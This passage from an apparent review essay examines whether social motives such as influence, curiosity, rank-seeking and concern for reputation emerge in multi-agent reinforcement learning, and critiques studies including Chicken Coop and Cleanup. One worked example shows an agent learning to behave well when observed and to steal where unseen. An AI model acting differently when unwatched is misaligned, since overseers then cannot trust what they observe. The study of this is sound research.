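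The influence reward, averaged over $k$'s actions, equals the mutual information between $k$'s actions and $j$'s. Jaques and colleagues therefore call it a social form of empowerment. Unlike empowerment, it rewards an agent only for influence the agent actually exerts.

The researchers added this reward to the points that agents earned in two five-player games, where each apple is worth one point. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while it is cleaning. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, so picking too many leaves fewer for everyone later. In both games, an agent can also give up a point to fire a beam that takes 50 points from whoever it hits.

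In the basic version, the program read the other agents' policies directly, and influence ran one way, from a few "influencers" to the rest. A second version let each agent send a symbol to the others at every step, and the influence reward trained only the choice of symbols. In the third version, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and estimated its own influence from those predictions, so any agent could influence any other. Each version had a control with the same kind of network and information but no influence reward.

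| Agents | Total points, *Cleanup* | Total points, *Harvest* |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agents | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method, which penalised unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated from predictions | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat ordinary agents, and agents with the influence reward generally beat the controls too, but they beat the earlier method in only three of the six comparisons. The scores come from the best settings the researchers found, with five random starts for each, although the advantage held when they averaged over the five best settings. *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a master's thesis from Utrecht University, combined curiosity and empowerment rewards in the same two games and found no conclusive effect. It used a different training method and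 did not tune the settings, so it is weak evidence against the influence reward, but it suggests that intrinsic rewards don't help automatically.

Distraction may also explain some of the improvement in the basic version. An agent with something to do besides picking apples may pick fewer of them, and in *Harvest* that alone can help the group. In an extreme case, Jaques and colleagues found that the group's total went up when one agent never learned to pick apples, and they excluded those runs. None of their controls gave agents an unrelated extra reward, so the experiments don't rule distraction out. It can't explain the improvement in the version with messages, because there the agents learned where to go and what to pick from the game's own points alone.

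### What the influencers did

In one *Cleanup* run with a single influencer, the other agents wandered while they waited for apples to grow. The influencer stayed still unless it was going for an apple. Its neighbours could therefore use its movements as a sign of apples they couldn't see, and when they changed course in response, the influencer earned an influence reward.

Messages worked in a similar way. Listeners earned only game points for their actions, so they had no reason to heed a message unless it helped them earn more. Across 100 combinations of settings and random starts in each game, agents whose behaviour depended more on messages also earned more points (correlation 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*). This is a little like prestige, since listeners were free to ignore the speaker. Jaques and colleagues add that a speaker gains nothing by lying to listeners it meets repeatedly,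 because they would learn to ignore it, though this might not hold for one-off encounters.

In a smaller test, one agent could start eating from an endless supply of apples or first let another agent out of a box. Ordinary agents never opened the box. Agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps.

That act was rewarded because it greatly changed the other agent's behaviour, though it also looks kind. Locking up a free agent could also change its behaviour a great deal, at least until it had fewer ways left to respond. The beam raises the same problem in the two games, since an agent influences others when they keep away from it to avoid a fine. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence through actions need not be cooperative. An influence reward could thus favour dominance in one setting and prestige in another, depending on what the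 agents can do to each other.

### Is an influence reward already a social motive?

Status brings influence, so a programmer who rewards influence has already put part of what makes status attractive into the reward function. The reward also counts only effects on other agents' actions, so an agent gets nothing for moving a rock. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge this social focus, describing their work as a search for "intrinsic social motivation". In the version based on predictions, an agent earned the reward only while the other agent was in view, because the predictions were more accurate then. The researchers noted that this might encourage agents to stay close together, but thought this reasonable because people seek company too.

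The influence reward is therefore an innate social drive, but it differs from a drive for status because it has no term for rank. Two agents can influence each other equally, and one can gain influence without the other losing any. Influence also doesn't always bring status. Someone who asks strangers for directions influences what they do but gains no standing from it.

If agents with this reward formed a hierarchy and competed for the top, rank-seeking could still have emerged as a means to influence. But their pursuit of influence itself would not be emergent. They would keep pursuing it in a devaluation test that made apples worthless, but only because the programmer had rewarded it. In *Cleanup*, the researchers got their best results with messages when they rewarded the part of the agent that chose symbols only for influence.

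A less obviously social rule would reward an agent for some pattern in its own experience that other agents happen to supply. Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, looked for such a rule to explain why young infants seek interaction with other people, apparently for its own sake. They doubted that newborns reason about counterfactuals, and objected that the task in the games Jaques used already gave agents a reason to coordinate. They also criticised earlier simulations that selected agents for staying close to each other, because something outside the agent then has to identify the other agent.

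### Two agents on a circle

Fernando and colleagues used the perceptual crossing task, which psychologists first ran with people. Two participants who can't see each other each use a mouse to move a marker along a line whose ends join. Each feels the same buzz whether their marker crosses the other person's marker, a stationary object, or a "shadow" that moves with the other person's marker at a fixed distance. When the two markers cross, both people feel a buzz, but when one crosses the other's shadow, only the one who crossed it does. People still spend most of their time with each other, often by taking turns to move.

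In episodes of 100 time steps, the simulated agents moved around a circle of length 1. At each time step, they could move 0.05 or stay where they were. They had access to their own position, their last action and reward, and whether they had just crossed something, but not what it was. They got no reward for any task. The researchers compared several intrinsic rewards, with five runs for each.

For curiosity, each agent had a small network that predicted whether it would cross something at the next step. If the network's confidence in its prediction was $p$, the agent received

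$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - p & \text{if the prediction was right} \\ p^{\,n} & \text{if it was wrong} \end{cases}$$

For example, when $n = 4$, an agent that makes a prediction with 90% confidence receives a reward of 0.66 if it is wrong and 0.1 if it is right. It therefore gets the most reward where it makes confident predictions that turn out to be wrong.

The imitation reward compared the first and second halves of the agent's last ten steps. The agent earned reward if it produced a pattern of crossings by moving and then, while still, felt something else produce the same pattern. It also earned reward if it felt a pattern while still and then reproduced it.

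The influence reward was looser. It used mutual information to measure how well the agent's active crossings predicted the crossings it felt afterwards while motionless. Fernando and colleagues paired it with a reward for "impressionability", which measured how well the crossings an agent felt while motionless predicted the ones it then produced. Both rewards depended on a recent rise in mutual information, which the program calculated by taking the figure for the last 20 short stretches of experience and subtracting the figure for the earliest 15 of those 20.

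To test whether agents anticipated their partners, the researchers kept the paired rewards and delayed every action by two steps. An agent could then match its partner's movements in time only by, in effect, predicting them.

Curiosity produced no overall preference for the other agent. In one typical run the agents preferred each other for a short time early in training, and in sample episodes they earned reward faster with the other agent or its shadow than with the stationary object. But they also learned to move back and forth over objects in ways that their own predictors kept failing to predict. With imitation, with influence and impressionability, and with the added delay, the agents spent more time crossing each other than anything else. In the delayed version they travelled round the circle together, each stopping now and then to let the other catch up.

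Some of this follows from how the researchers defined the rewards. A stationary object can't change what an agent feels while the agent is still, so the agent can never get imitation or influence rewards from it. The shadow is a better test because it moves and agents could get some reward from it, but its owner doesn't feel the crossing and so can't respond. The agents' preference for each other over the shadow shows that they had learned to find something that responds, although no input identified it. They had not learned to recognise agents in general, since each trained with only one partner and Fernando and colleagues don't expect the behaviour to carry over to others.

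The reward for being impressionable affected contact less than expected. Agents rewarded only for influence crossed each other about as often as agents rewarded for both. The agents took turns, and one close enough to influence its partner was also close enough for its partner to influence it.

The impressionability reward made more difference when one agent's points depended on where the other went. The researchers gave agent A a point for each step that agent B spent in one half of the circle and took away a point for each step in the other half. Only A knew which half was which, and B got no points wherever it went. With no intrinsic rewards, B did not cooperate. With both the influence and impressionability rewards, A learned to lead B to the half that earned A points by interacting with it. When both agents had only the influence reward, A had more difficulty doing this. Similarly, the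 best basic agents that Jaques and colleagues had trained in *Cleanup* were rewarded for being influenced as well as for influencing.

In this last experiment, B came to value A's company, and A used this to get what it wanted. People with status do the same when others go out of their way to spend time with them. But the researchers had given B a reward that made it value A's company, and they had also decided in advance which agent would lead.

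### An infant with an attentive caregiver

Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, came to a more favourable conclusion about curiosity. They put a virtual infant in a simulated room with two balls and a caregiver, and gave it no reward for any task or for social contact. The infant could turn, move around and swing its arms. If it faced something with an arm held straight out for five time steps, the caregiver's script treated this as pointing and started a game:

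- **Hide.** If the infant pointed at the caregiver, the caregiver went behind the infant, waited for it to look round, and moved again.
- **Roll.** If the infant pointed at the pink ball, the caregiver fetched it, waited for the infant to look, and rolled the ball to it.
- **Chase.** If the infant pointed at the green ball, the caregiver kept throwing it around the room and fetching it back.

If the infant never pointed, the caregiver just watched it for the whole episode of 2,000 steps.

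The researchers tried four kinds of curiosity. *Surprise* rewarded the infant when its predictions were wrong. *Uncertainty* rewarded it when ten predictors gave different forecasts of what would happen next. *Novelty* rewarded unfamiliar observations. *Learning progress* rewarded improvement in the infant's predictions, measured against an older version of its predictor in one of two ways. The researchers trained three infants with each reward for 20 million steps and compared them with infants that acted at random.

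| Reward | Hide | Roll | Chase | Any game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 30% | 9% | 0% | 39% |
| Surprise | 7% | 64% | 2% | 73% |
| Uncertainty | 38% | 35% | 14% | 87% |
| Novelty | 15% | 53% | 23% | 91% |
| Learning progress, fixed delay | 23% | 14% | 4% | 42% |
| Learning progress, running average | 7% | 3% | 4% | 14% |

The percentages are the share of episodes in which each game started. Novelty and uncertainty led to the most play. The two versions of learning progress did no better than random behaviour, and in some cases clearly worse, so not every form of curiosity increased play. When rewarded for surprise, the infant often started a game of Roll but then spent most of its time batting the ball between its own arms. It could never predict the ball's motion well, so it kept earning the reward.

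Doyle and colleagues conclude that basic social interaction can arise from curiosity without any social reward. That is fair if "social interaction" means starting and joining the caregiver's games, but the evidence that the infants were interested in the caregiver itself is much weaker. Hide is the only game without a ball, and infants with the novelty reward started it half as often as infants acting at random. Only one game could start per episode, so more ball games left fewer episodes for Hide. Even so, the infants' choice of games suggests that much of the caregiver's appeal lay in what it did with the balls, and a machine that threw a ball whenever the infant pointed might have appealed to them just as much.

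Some of the pointing may also have been accidental. Infants with the novelty or uncertainty reward turned in more directions and covered far more of the room than random ones, which gave them more chances to point at something. A second experiment, in which all the infants had the uncertainty reward, varied how often the caregiver was available to respond, from 1% to 99% of episodes. Comparing how often infants pointed at attentive and inattentive caregivers would have helped to show whether the pointing was intentional, but the researchers measured the infants' predictions instead. Infants with a rarely responsive caregiver concentrated on exploring their own bodies. Those with a highly responsive one met more difficult events involving the balls and the caregiver, and learned to predict them better.

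### Why the two studies disagree about curiosity

In the virtual nursery, the caregiver was the best source of new events. It watched and waited at the start of every episode, and in the main experiment it always responded when the infant pointed. The balls moved only when the infant hit them or the caregiver picked them up. A curious agent had much less to gain from company on the circle. The other agent there was a learner pursuing its own reward and was not scripted to respond, and all it could add to its partner's experience was the same buzz that an object gave.

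The studies also used different kinds of curiosity. The reward in the circle study was highest for confident mistakes, so it was closest to the surprise reward in the nursery study, and the two had rather similar effects. The circle agent kept crossing an object at the edge of what it could predict, and the nursery agent kept hitting a ball. Fernando and colleagues did not try the novelty and uncertainty rewards that worked best for Doyle, so their result counts against one form of curiosity more than against curiosity in general.

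Finally, the two studies used different tests. Doyle and colleagues counted games and compared the total with chance. Fernando and colleagues used a harder test, which required a preference for the other agent over rival sources of stimulation. The nursery had no rival to the caregivers that also moved balls around. Together, the studies suggest that a curious agent approaches others when they are the most interesting thing available, and leaves when something else is more interesting.

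Human infants may find a caregiver's response rewarding in itself. That would help explain why, in experiments Fernando and colleagues cite, infants become very distressed when a caregiver suddenly holds a neutral face. The virtual infants with a rarely responsive caregiver explored their own bodies instead, but the comparison is loose because they had never known an attentive caregiver.

### From influence to regard

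A reward for influence gives an agent a more lasting reason to stay near others, because the agent can get that reward only from something that responds. Jaques and colleagues mention an earlier video-game opponent built by Guckelsberger and co-workers that tried to maximise its control over the player's next state and mostly just stayed near the player. In *PIMAEX*, Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025) drew on both curiosity and influence to design a reward that agents can use to encourage one another to explore.

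None of these experiments produced an agent that cared how others regarded it. The closest case is the speaker that would lose its listeners if its messages stopped being useful. It has a reason to remain credible, but only as a means to influence, and it doesn't need to estimate what the listeners think of it. The agents that learned to predict others predicted only others' actions. They could become very good at this without learning whether their neighbours liked them, feared them or had no opinion of them.

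A follow-up to the circle experiments, *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025), proposes that people are intrinsically motivated to be understood, and that judging whether they have succeeded provides a social feedback signal. This motivation is closer to a concern with other people's minds, but it is still not pride, since someone can understand a person well and think little of them.

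Jaques and colleagues suggest an extension in which an agent simulates how its actions affect another agent's value function, which estimates future reward. They call this a form of empathy. The agent could then estimate how good its actions are for the other agent, which is one of the things it would need to anticipate praise. It would still need a reason to act on that estimate. The influence reward doesn't provide one, because an action that harmed the other agent could change that agent's behaviour as much as one that helped it.

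## Rank orders among agents that get no reward for rank

Agents can settle into a stable rank order even when none of them is rewarded for rank. Biologists first showed this in simulations of insect colonies, where the agents had no reward function at all. In later experiments, reinforcement learning agents rewarded only for points in a game also formed hierarchies. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, one pendulum dominated because it had more torque, but most of the agents in this section start out equal.

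### Winners keep winning

In many species, an animal that has just won a fight is more likely to win its next one, even against a new opponent, and a loser is more likely to lose again. *Game theory in biology* describes this winner–loser effect as common but not universal. *Towards the integration of social dominance and spatial structure* (Hemelrijk, 2000) describes a simulated bumblebee colony into which Hogeweg and Hesper built the effect in 1983. The queen stopped the workers from laying eggs by winning fights with them. The workers split into an elite and a common class, and when the colony grew too large for the queen to suppress everyone, some workers climbed in rank and began to lay.

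Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg (1995) built similar models from data on paper wasps and assumed that the wasps don't recognise one another. The following year, Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg (1996), in *Mathematical Model of Self-Organizing Hierarchies in Animal Societies*, gave each animal a number $F$, its "force". Animal $i$ beats animal $j$ with probability

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta (F_i - F_j)}}$$

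where $\eta$ determines how much a difference in force matters. After each fight the winner's force goes up by a fixed amount and the loser's goes down, usually by 1 each. With $\eta = 1$, two equal animals, A and B, can drift apart very quickly:

| Fights so far | Force of A | Force of B | A's chance of winning the next fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| A has won one | 1 | −1 | 88% |
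| A has won two | 2 | −2 | 98% |
| A has won three | 3 | −3 | 99.8% |

Suppose agent A beats agent B in their first fight by luck. B then has a 12% chance of evening the score by winning the second fight, and only a slightly higher chance of ever catching up, even if they fight forever. *Opinion Dynamics and Sociophysics* (2007) calls such hierarchies "purely accidental, without any merit".

Many versions of the model also include forgetting, which pulls every animal's force back towards zero, so a hierarchy lasts only if the animals fight often enough. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) reports that in a version where the animals wander around a grid, they stay roughly equal when the grid is sparsely populated and form a hierarchy above a critical density. Malarz explains in *Bonabeau model on a fully connected graph* that when fights are rare, the animals forget the hierarchy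 faster than they rebuild it.

An observer could easily read motives into the agents in Hemelrijk's own model, DomWorld. Where aggression is fierce, high-ranking agents tend to end up in the middle of the group, though no rule makes them prefer it, because losers run away and so spend more time at the edge. Hemelrijk also tried different rules for attacking. Under one rule, agents attacked at every opportunity, as an animal striving for rank might, while under another they attacked less when the difference in rank was clear, as an animal avoiding pointless fights might. Steep hierarchies could form under either rule, though with different side effects.

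### Do real animals work like this?

Lindquist and Chase studied groups of four hens and doubted that the winner–loser effect could explain the hens' hierarchies. Nearly all of the hierarchies were linear, meaning the hens could be ranked from top to bottom with no cycles (such as A dominates B, B dominates C, and C dominates A). Lindquist and Chase suggested that hens know the hierarchy and actively try to keep it linear. That would be a motive concerned with rank, though not necessarily a wish to be at the top.

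van Haeringen and Hemelrijk (2022), in *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure*, replied with simulations in DomWorld, whose agents have no such aim. They raised the intensity of aggression until the simulated hierarchies were as linear as the real ones, so the match in linearity is no evidence for the model. Some features they had not fitted also came out close. Repeated attacks on the same opponent made up 52% of fights in the model and 49% in hens. But the longest series was 17 attacks in the model and about 120 in hens, and hens often struck back at once, which the agents rarely did.

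The researchers then fixed each agent's strength at its value from the end of an earlier run, so that winning no longer changed it. Linearity fell only from 98% to 96%. Once agents differ in strength, a hierarchy depends little on the winner–loser effect, so it is hard to tell from a finished hierarchy how the differences arose. In *Dominance Orders in Animal Societies* (1999), Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg themselves warned that winner and loser effects are equally consistent with differences that existed beforehand, since an animal that keeps winning may simply be strong. The simulations show only that a hierarchy can form without initial differences in strength or a desire for rank.

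### Why it pays to give way

Unlike the animals in these models, a learning agent chooses whether to give way, so it needs a reason to do so. Game theorists explain deference with the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose to press on ("hawk") or give way ("dove"). The table shows one player's points, with payoffs from the main experiment described below. The game is the same for both players.

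| | The other plays dove | The other plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Play dove** | 0 | −2 |
| **Play hawk** | 5 | −10 |

Against a rival who always presses on, giving way costs 2 points and pressing on costs 10, so it is best to give way. Against a rival who always gives way, pressing on earns 5 points and giving way earns nothing. If the rival plays hawk with probability $q$, hawk is the better choice when

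$$5(1 - q) - 10q > -2q, \quad \text{that is, when } q < \tfrac{5}{13} \approx 0.38$$

Once one player usually presses on and the other usually gives way, neither can gain by changing its behavior alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, and Chicken has a second one with the roles reversed. The payoffs above are the same for both players, so a rival's "strength" may be only its record of pressing on. If one player really were weaker and a fight would hurt it more, it would have an additional reason to yield.

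### Six agents in *Chicken Coop*

*Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) adapts Chicken into a group game called *Chicken Coop*. In each episode, the program divides six agents into random pairs, and each pair plays one round. An agent observes only its opponent's identity, as a number from 0 to 5, and not the opponent's past choices or how other pairs play. Its reward is its points from the table, with nothing added for rank, influence or curiosity.

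Each agent had its own neural network and trained only with the other five in its group. The researchers trained 300 such groups using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and limits how far the policy can change at once. The policies updated after every 512 episodes, so any two agents met about a hundred times between updates.

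The measure of dominance comes from animal research. An agent's aggressiveness towards an opponent is the share of their meetings in which it plays hawk. A is dominant over B if A's aggressiveness towards B exceeds B's towards A by more than 0.55. For example, A is dominant if it plays hawk in 90% of their meetings and B does so in 10%.

In the four sample groups that the researchers show in detail, every pair of agents developed such a relationship, but which agent came out on top varied from group to group. The 300 groups produced 248 different hierarchies, none of which appeared more than three times. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, whereas about 98% of hierarchies would if a coin toss settled each of the 15 relationships in a group. A likely explanation is that an agent uses the same network for all its opponents, so learning to press on against one may also make it a little bolder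 with the rest, much as the winner–loser effect would.

With these payoffs, the six agents in a linear hierarchy average 5, 3.6, 2.2, 0.8, −0.6 and −2 points per round, from top to bottom. If all six instead played hawk at random with probability 5/13, each would average about −0.77. Every agent except the bottom one therefore does better in the hierarchy, and even the bottom agent can't improve its score by refusing to yield.

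To test whether the agents needed to recognise each other, the researchers sometimes replaced the opponent's number with a random one. They trained ten groups at each of 11 levels of accuracy, from always random to always correct. The two agents in a pair differed more in aggressiveness the more accurately agents could identify their opponents. Some inequality is possible even without recognition, because if two agents always play hawk and the other four always play dove, none of the six gains by switching. But a full order from first to sixth requires agents to treat different opponents differently.

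### How the order persists and spreads

A subordinate that plays hawk against a dominant agent will probably get −10 points instead of −2. Rachum and colleagues therefore describe every agent above the bottom as an enforcer of the hierarchy. The dominant agent loses even more from the clash, getting −10 instead of 5. It has learned to play hawk because this usually earns points, and punishing the subordinate is a side effect. If the subordinate kept playing hawk more than 5/13 of the time, the dominant agent would do better to give way, and continued learning could reverse the relationship.

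The researchers also tested whether newcomers would learn an existing hierarchy. They took up to four agents from a trained group and filled the remaining places with untrained ones. Each newcomer took over the identity number of an agent that had left, so the experienced agents treated it as they had treated its predecessor, giving way if the number was high-ranking and pressing on if it was low-ranking.

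The researchers then looked only at relationships between pairs of newcomers, whose predecessors were both gone. In groups of two experienced agents and four newcomers, a median of 80% of these relationships matched the old hierarchy, compared with 50% expected by chance. The experienced agents could not show newcomers how to treat each other, so the newcomers probably learned to be generally bold or cautious from how the experienced agents treated them, and then behaved the same way among themselves. Rachum and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy could pass this way through an endless series of groups, but they tested only one handover.

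### Comparison with hens and mice

The researchers compared their results with records of 14 groups of four hens. Both the agents and the hens tended to keep their rank, whether it was high or low. The researchers also compared 30 groups of 12 agents with 20 groups of 12 male mice. In both the agent and mouse groups, the highest and lowest ranks were the least likely to be part of a cycle.

This is weaker evidence of a common mechanism than it may seem. Rachum and colleagues chose the learning rate for the larger groups to make those groups as similar to the mice as possible. The pattern in the cycles is also largely what chance would produce, because cycles placed at random would tend to spare the top and bottom ranks too. A cycle of three occupies three neighbouring ranks, so it could fall in ten places among 12 ranks. Only one of those places includes the top rank, while three include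 any given rank near the middle.

Learning speed also affected how stable the ranks were. In early trials with higher learning rates, agents held a rank for a while and then moved to another, which also happens in animal groups.

### If rank stopped paying

In *Chicken Coop*, a higher rank always brings more points, so watching the agents play can't show whether they want rank itself or only the points. The devaluation and extinction tests could distinguish the two, but they would need some changes to work on these agents.

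Setting every payoff to zero after training would reveal nothing while learning was off, because the agents see only the opponent's number, so they would act as before. Switching learning back on might not help much either. The simple value rule described earlier makes a useless habit fade, but PPO changes behaviour only when some actions turn out better or worse than expected. Once the agents had learned to expect zero from every action, PPO would stop changing their behaviour. Much of the old hierarchy could survive, and an observer might take this as evidence that the agents wanted rank for its own sake.

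A better test would make agents lose points for dominating others. If playing hawk against a dove lost an agent 1 point instead of earning it 5, dove would be the better choice against every opponent. Agents rewarded only for points would gradually learn to play dove, though this could take a long time if they had almost stopped trying it. An agent that wanted rank for its own sake would give up the point to stay on top.

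For the extinction test, the experimenter could restore the original payoffs and have a top-ranked agent play against opponents that choose between hawk and dove by tossing a coin. Hawk would then average −2.5 points and dove −1, so an agent that had always played hawk would learn to play dove. These agents would probably abandon dominance in both tests, because their reward function contains only points.

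Rachum and colleagues report neither test, and their 2025 republication of the study adds no experiment that would settle the matter. Nobody else appears to have published either test for these agents. Running one would not be hard, because the study's code is public.

A related study, *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025), defines hierarchy by dependence instead of conflict. It gives each agent $i$ a score

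$$D_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \left( \left| \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial O_i} \right| - \left| \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial O_j} \right| \right)$$

The first term measures how much another agent's action $a_j$ changes with $i$'s state $O_i$, and the second measures how much $i$'s action changes with the other's state. In any pair, the agent with the higher score counts as the leader. Two scores are almost never equal, so this rule yields a hierarchy in nearly any group whose members respond to one another. Such a hierarchy is even weaker evidence of a motive than a pecking order is.

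### What the agents in *Chicken Coop* lack

These experiments show that stable ranks, deference and the punishment of upstarts can all result from learning which opponents to avoid, so their presence in a human group doesn't mean that people want status for its own sake.

*Chicken Coop* clearly demonstrates the first of the four meanings of emergence, a rank order. It provides less evidence that agents seek rank even as a means, because they can't plan to improve their position. Suppose a subordinate challenged a dominant rival ten times and the rival then gave way for good. The subordinate would lose 80 points compared with yielding, but it would get 7 more points than before in each later meeting, so it would be ahead after 12 of them. An ambitious person might take that risk, but the agents' training doesn't count the later gains, because every episode ends after one round and they learn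 only from the points in that round.

Rachum and colleagues propose using algorithms that let an agent take account of how its rivals learn. Such an agent could fight now to teach a rival to yield later, which would be much closer to seeking rank as a means to an end. They also suggest attaching sacrifices and risks to high rank, since in animal and human groups these can outweigh the benefits.

*Chicken Coop* also has no equivalent of prestige. The agents have no skills to share and can help one another only by giving way, so they have nothing to admire in each other. No agent sees how two others treat each other, so it can't gain a reputation with the rest by pressing on against one rival.

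## Agents that learn from praise, blame and reputation

The agents in *Chicken Coop* had no audience. Once agents have one that responds to what it sees, they can learn to care about its reactions in the same way as they learn to care about anything else that leads to reward:

1. An agent does something that others can see, or that leaves a visible trace.
2. The others respond, for example by helping, avoiding or punishing it.
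3. Their response changes the reward the agent gets later.
4. Learning carries that change back to the act, and also to any sign that others were watching. The agent ends up managing what they see.

Suppose, for illustration, that taking an apple out of turn earns an agent 1 point, but costs it a fine of 10 points two steps later if another agent sees it. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a probability $q$ of being seen, the theft is worth

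$$1 - 0.9^2 \times 10\,q = 1 - 8.1\,q$$

points, so it pays only when $q$ is below about 0.12. In the open, where $q$ might be 0.5, the agent loses about 3 points per theft on average. Behind a tree, where $q$ might be 0.05, it gains 0.6. An agent that can tell the two places apart learns to behave well in the open and steal behind the tree. An agent that can't tell them apart, and spends equal time in each, loses 1.2 points per theft on average and learns to stop altogether. It would look as though it had internalised the rule, when it had only failed to notice where it could safely break it.

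Researchers who simulate this process usually write some of the steps into the program, which leaves the agents less to learn.

### A built-in need for company

Volkmer and Alsabah (2022), in *Group cohesion in multi-agent scenarios as an emergent behavior*, wrote in almost everything. Their agents follow PSI, a theory of motivation by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, and have five needs: freedom from pain, energy, affiliation (company and belonging), certainty and competence. Each need works like a leaking tank, and the agent prefers actions that it expects to refill the tanks that are low. The strength of its motive for action $a$ is

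$$m_a = c_a\Big(u_a + \sum_i w_i\, \max(0,\ \text{target}_i - \text{level}_i)\; E_a^i\Big)$$

Here $E_a^i$ is how much the agent expects the action to fill tank $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that need (3 for pain, 2 for energy and 1 for each of the others). The urgency $u_a$ rises, for example, when food is in sight. The factor $c_a$ averages the agent's competence level and the action's estimated chance of success. The agent takes the action with the strongest motive. The actions, such as exploring, sharing food, healing and attacking, are ready-made scripts. Agents update their estimates of how well each script works, but they don't use reinforcement learning to find new behaviour.

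Each agent also keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent it has met. Members of its own group start at about 0.75, and members of a rival group start at about −0.9 or −0.5, depending on the scenario. A friendly exchange raises the score by 0.1, and an attack lowers it by 0.1. Agents can tell each other their scores for a third agent, so an agent can have a reputation with others it has never met. If the listener already has a score for that agent, it moves its score 80% of the way to the speaker's.

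The scores change what an action brings. If an agent gives the other a score of $s$, the program multiplies the effect on affiliation by $s + 1$ and the effect of an attack on certainty by $-s^3$. With the published settings, this works out as follows:

| Effect on the agent's own needs | Towards a group member ($s = 0.75$) | Towards a rival ($s = -0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack: affiliation | −0.44 | −0.03 |
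| Successful attack: certainty | −0.15 | +0.26 |
| Successful attack: competence | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Giving food: affiliation | +0.35 | +0.02 |

Attacking a rival fills two tanks with almost no loss to the attacker, while feeding a rival brings almost no affiliation. Volkmer and Alsabah describe altruism within the group and hostility towards outsiders as emergent, but both follow fairly directly from these numbers.

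The researchers ran three scenarios nine times each, and some of the results were less predictable. With a single group, some agents began by attacking their neighbours, because competence was the only thing they lacked. They mostly stopped once the attacks had lowered their affiliation and got them hurt. The agents then settled into pairs of friends who exchanged information between meals. When a pair kept rejecting a third agent, its competence and certainty could fall so low that it attacked.

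A very hostile second group led to more attacks, mostly on rivals after the groups had met. Ties within each group grew stronger because agents had to move around more and met more of their own group. Even so, agents fought less than the researchers had expected, and in four of the nine runs some had friendly dealings with rivals. With the milder starting score of −0.5, friendly ties between the groups formed in every run.

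The affiliation need is a built-in social drive, but it isn't a concern for reputation. An agent gets more affiliation from another agent it likes, and the formula doesn't include whether the other agent likes it back.

### Praise calculated by the program

Sequeira, Melo and colleagues (2011), in *Emerging Social Awareness*, borrowed two social signals from the same theory but let the agents learn how to act. Two agents look for food in a small grid. An agent is full for one step after eating, and becomes hungry if it goes 30 steps without food. Its reward is

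$$r = \theta_F\,\phi_F + \theta_e\,\phi_e + \theta_i\,\phi_i$$

The food signal $\phi_F$ is +1 when the agent is full and −0.15 when it is hungry. The other two signals are about taking turns, and apply only when the agent was the last to eat and has food in front of it again:

- **The external signal**, $\phi_e$, is +1 if the agent holds back and −1 if it tries to eat, provided the other agent is there and trying to eat too.
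- **The internal signal**, $\phi_i$, is also +1 for holding back and −1 for trying to eat, but applies whether or not the other agent is there.

Sequeira and colleagues interpret the external signal as acceptance by the other agent. But the other agent only tries to eat. The program computes the approval or disapproval, so neither agent has to learn what the other values.

The researchers tried different weights $\theta$ and kept those that gave the two agents the highest combined fitness, which depends only on food and hunger. They compared these agents with agents that learned from the food signal alone, averaging the results over 100 trials of 100,000 steps.

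| Scenario | Best weights (food, external, internal) | Combined fitness with best weights | Combined fitness with food signal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One food source, closer to whoever ate last | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2,356 | −4,030 |
| Two food sources | 0.20, 0.80, 0.00 | 13,970 | 13,629 |
| One food source, and one agent wins every clash | 0.14, 0.57, 0.29 | 8,019 | 442 |

The social signals made a large difference when food was scarce, because without them one agent tended to starve. With two food sources, the signals raised the pair's combined fitness by only 2.5%. Sequeira and colleagues conclude that sharing has little effect on each agent's individual fitness, but they report scores for the pair, not for each agent. In the last scenario, the stronger agent could have eaten whenever it liked, so it presumably gave up some food by sharing.

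The internal signal comes closest to pride of all the rewards discussed so far. It rewards an agent in private for an act that would help someone else. But the programmer decided which act earns the reward, and the agent has no estimate of what others value. The formula would even reward an agent for hovering around food that nobody else wants.

In 2022, volunteers announced aintelope, a project to find out how few such drives would be enough. It builds on Steven Byrnes's work on brain-like AI. The team collected more than 60 candidate instincts and built a simple simulated world. They set out to show that a small set of instincts can produce complex behaviour, shorten training and lead groups of agents to act as if they valued altruism or honesty. In its first status report, the team describes slow but steady progress, with volunteers doing all the work until September 2023. Success would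 be most informative about emergence if the small set contained no social instincts. If it included a liking for approval, as in Byrnes's Approval Reward, altruism would be much less surprising.

### A penalty for falling behind

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, also put a concern for reputation into the reward function, but they compared the result with people playing the same game. They used *Cleanup*, the river-cleaning game from the experiments on social influence. On top of its points for apples, each agent received

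$$r_i = -\alpha\,\max(\bar{c} - c_{\text{self}},\, 0) - \beta\,\max(c_{\text{self}} - \bar{c},\, 0)$$

where $c_{\text{self}}$ measures how much the agent has cleaned recently and $\bar{c}$ is the group average. The researchers drew $\alpha$ from the range 2.4 to 3.0 and $\beta$ from 0.16 to 0.20, so falling below the average costs an agent about 15 times as much as exceeding it by the same amount.

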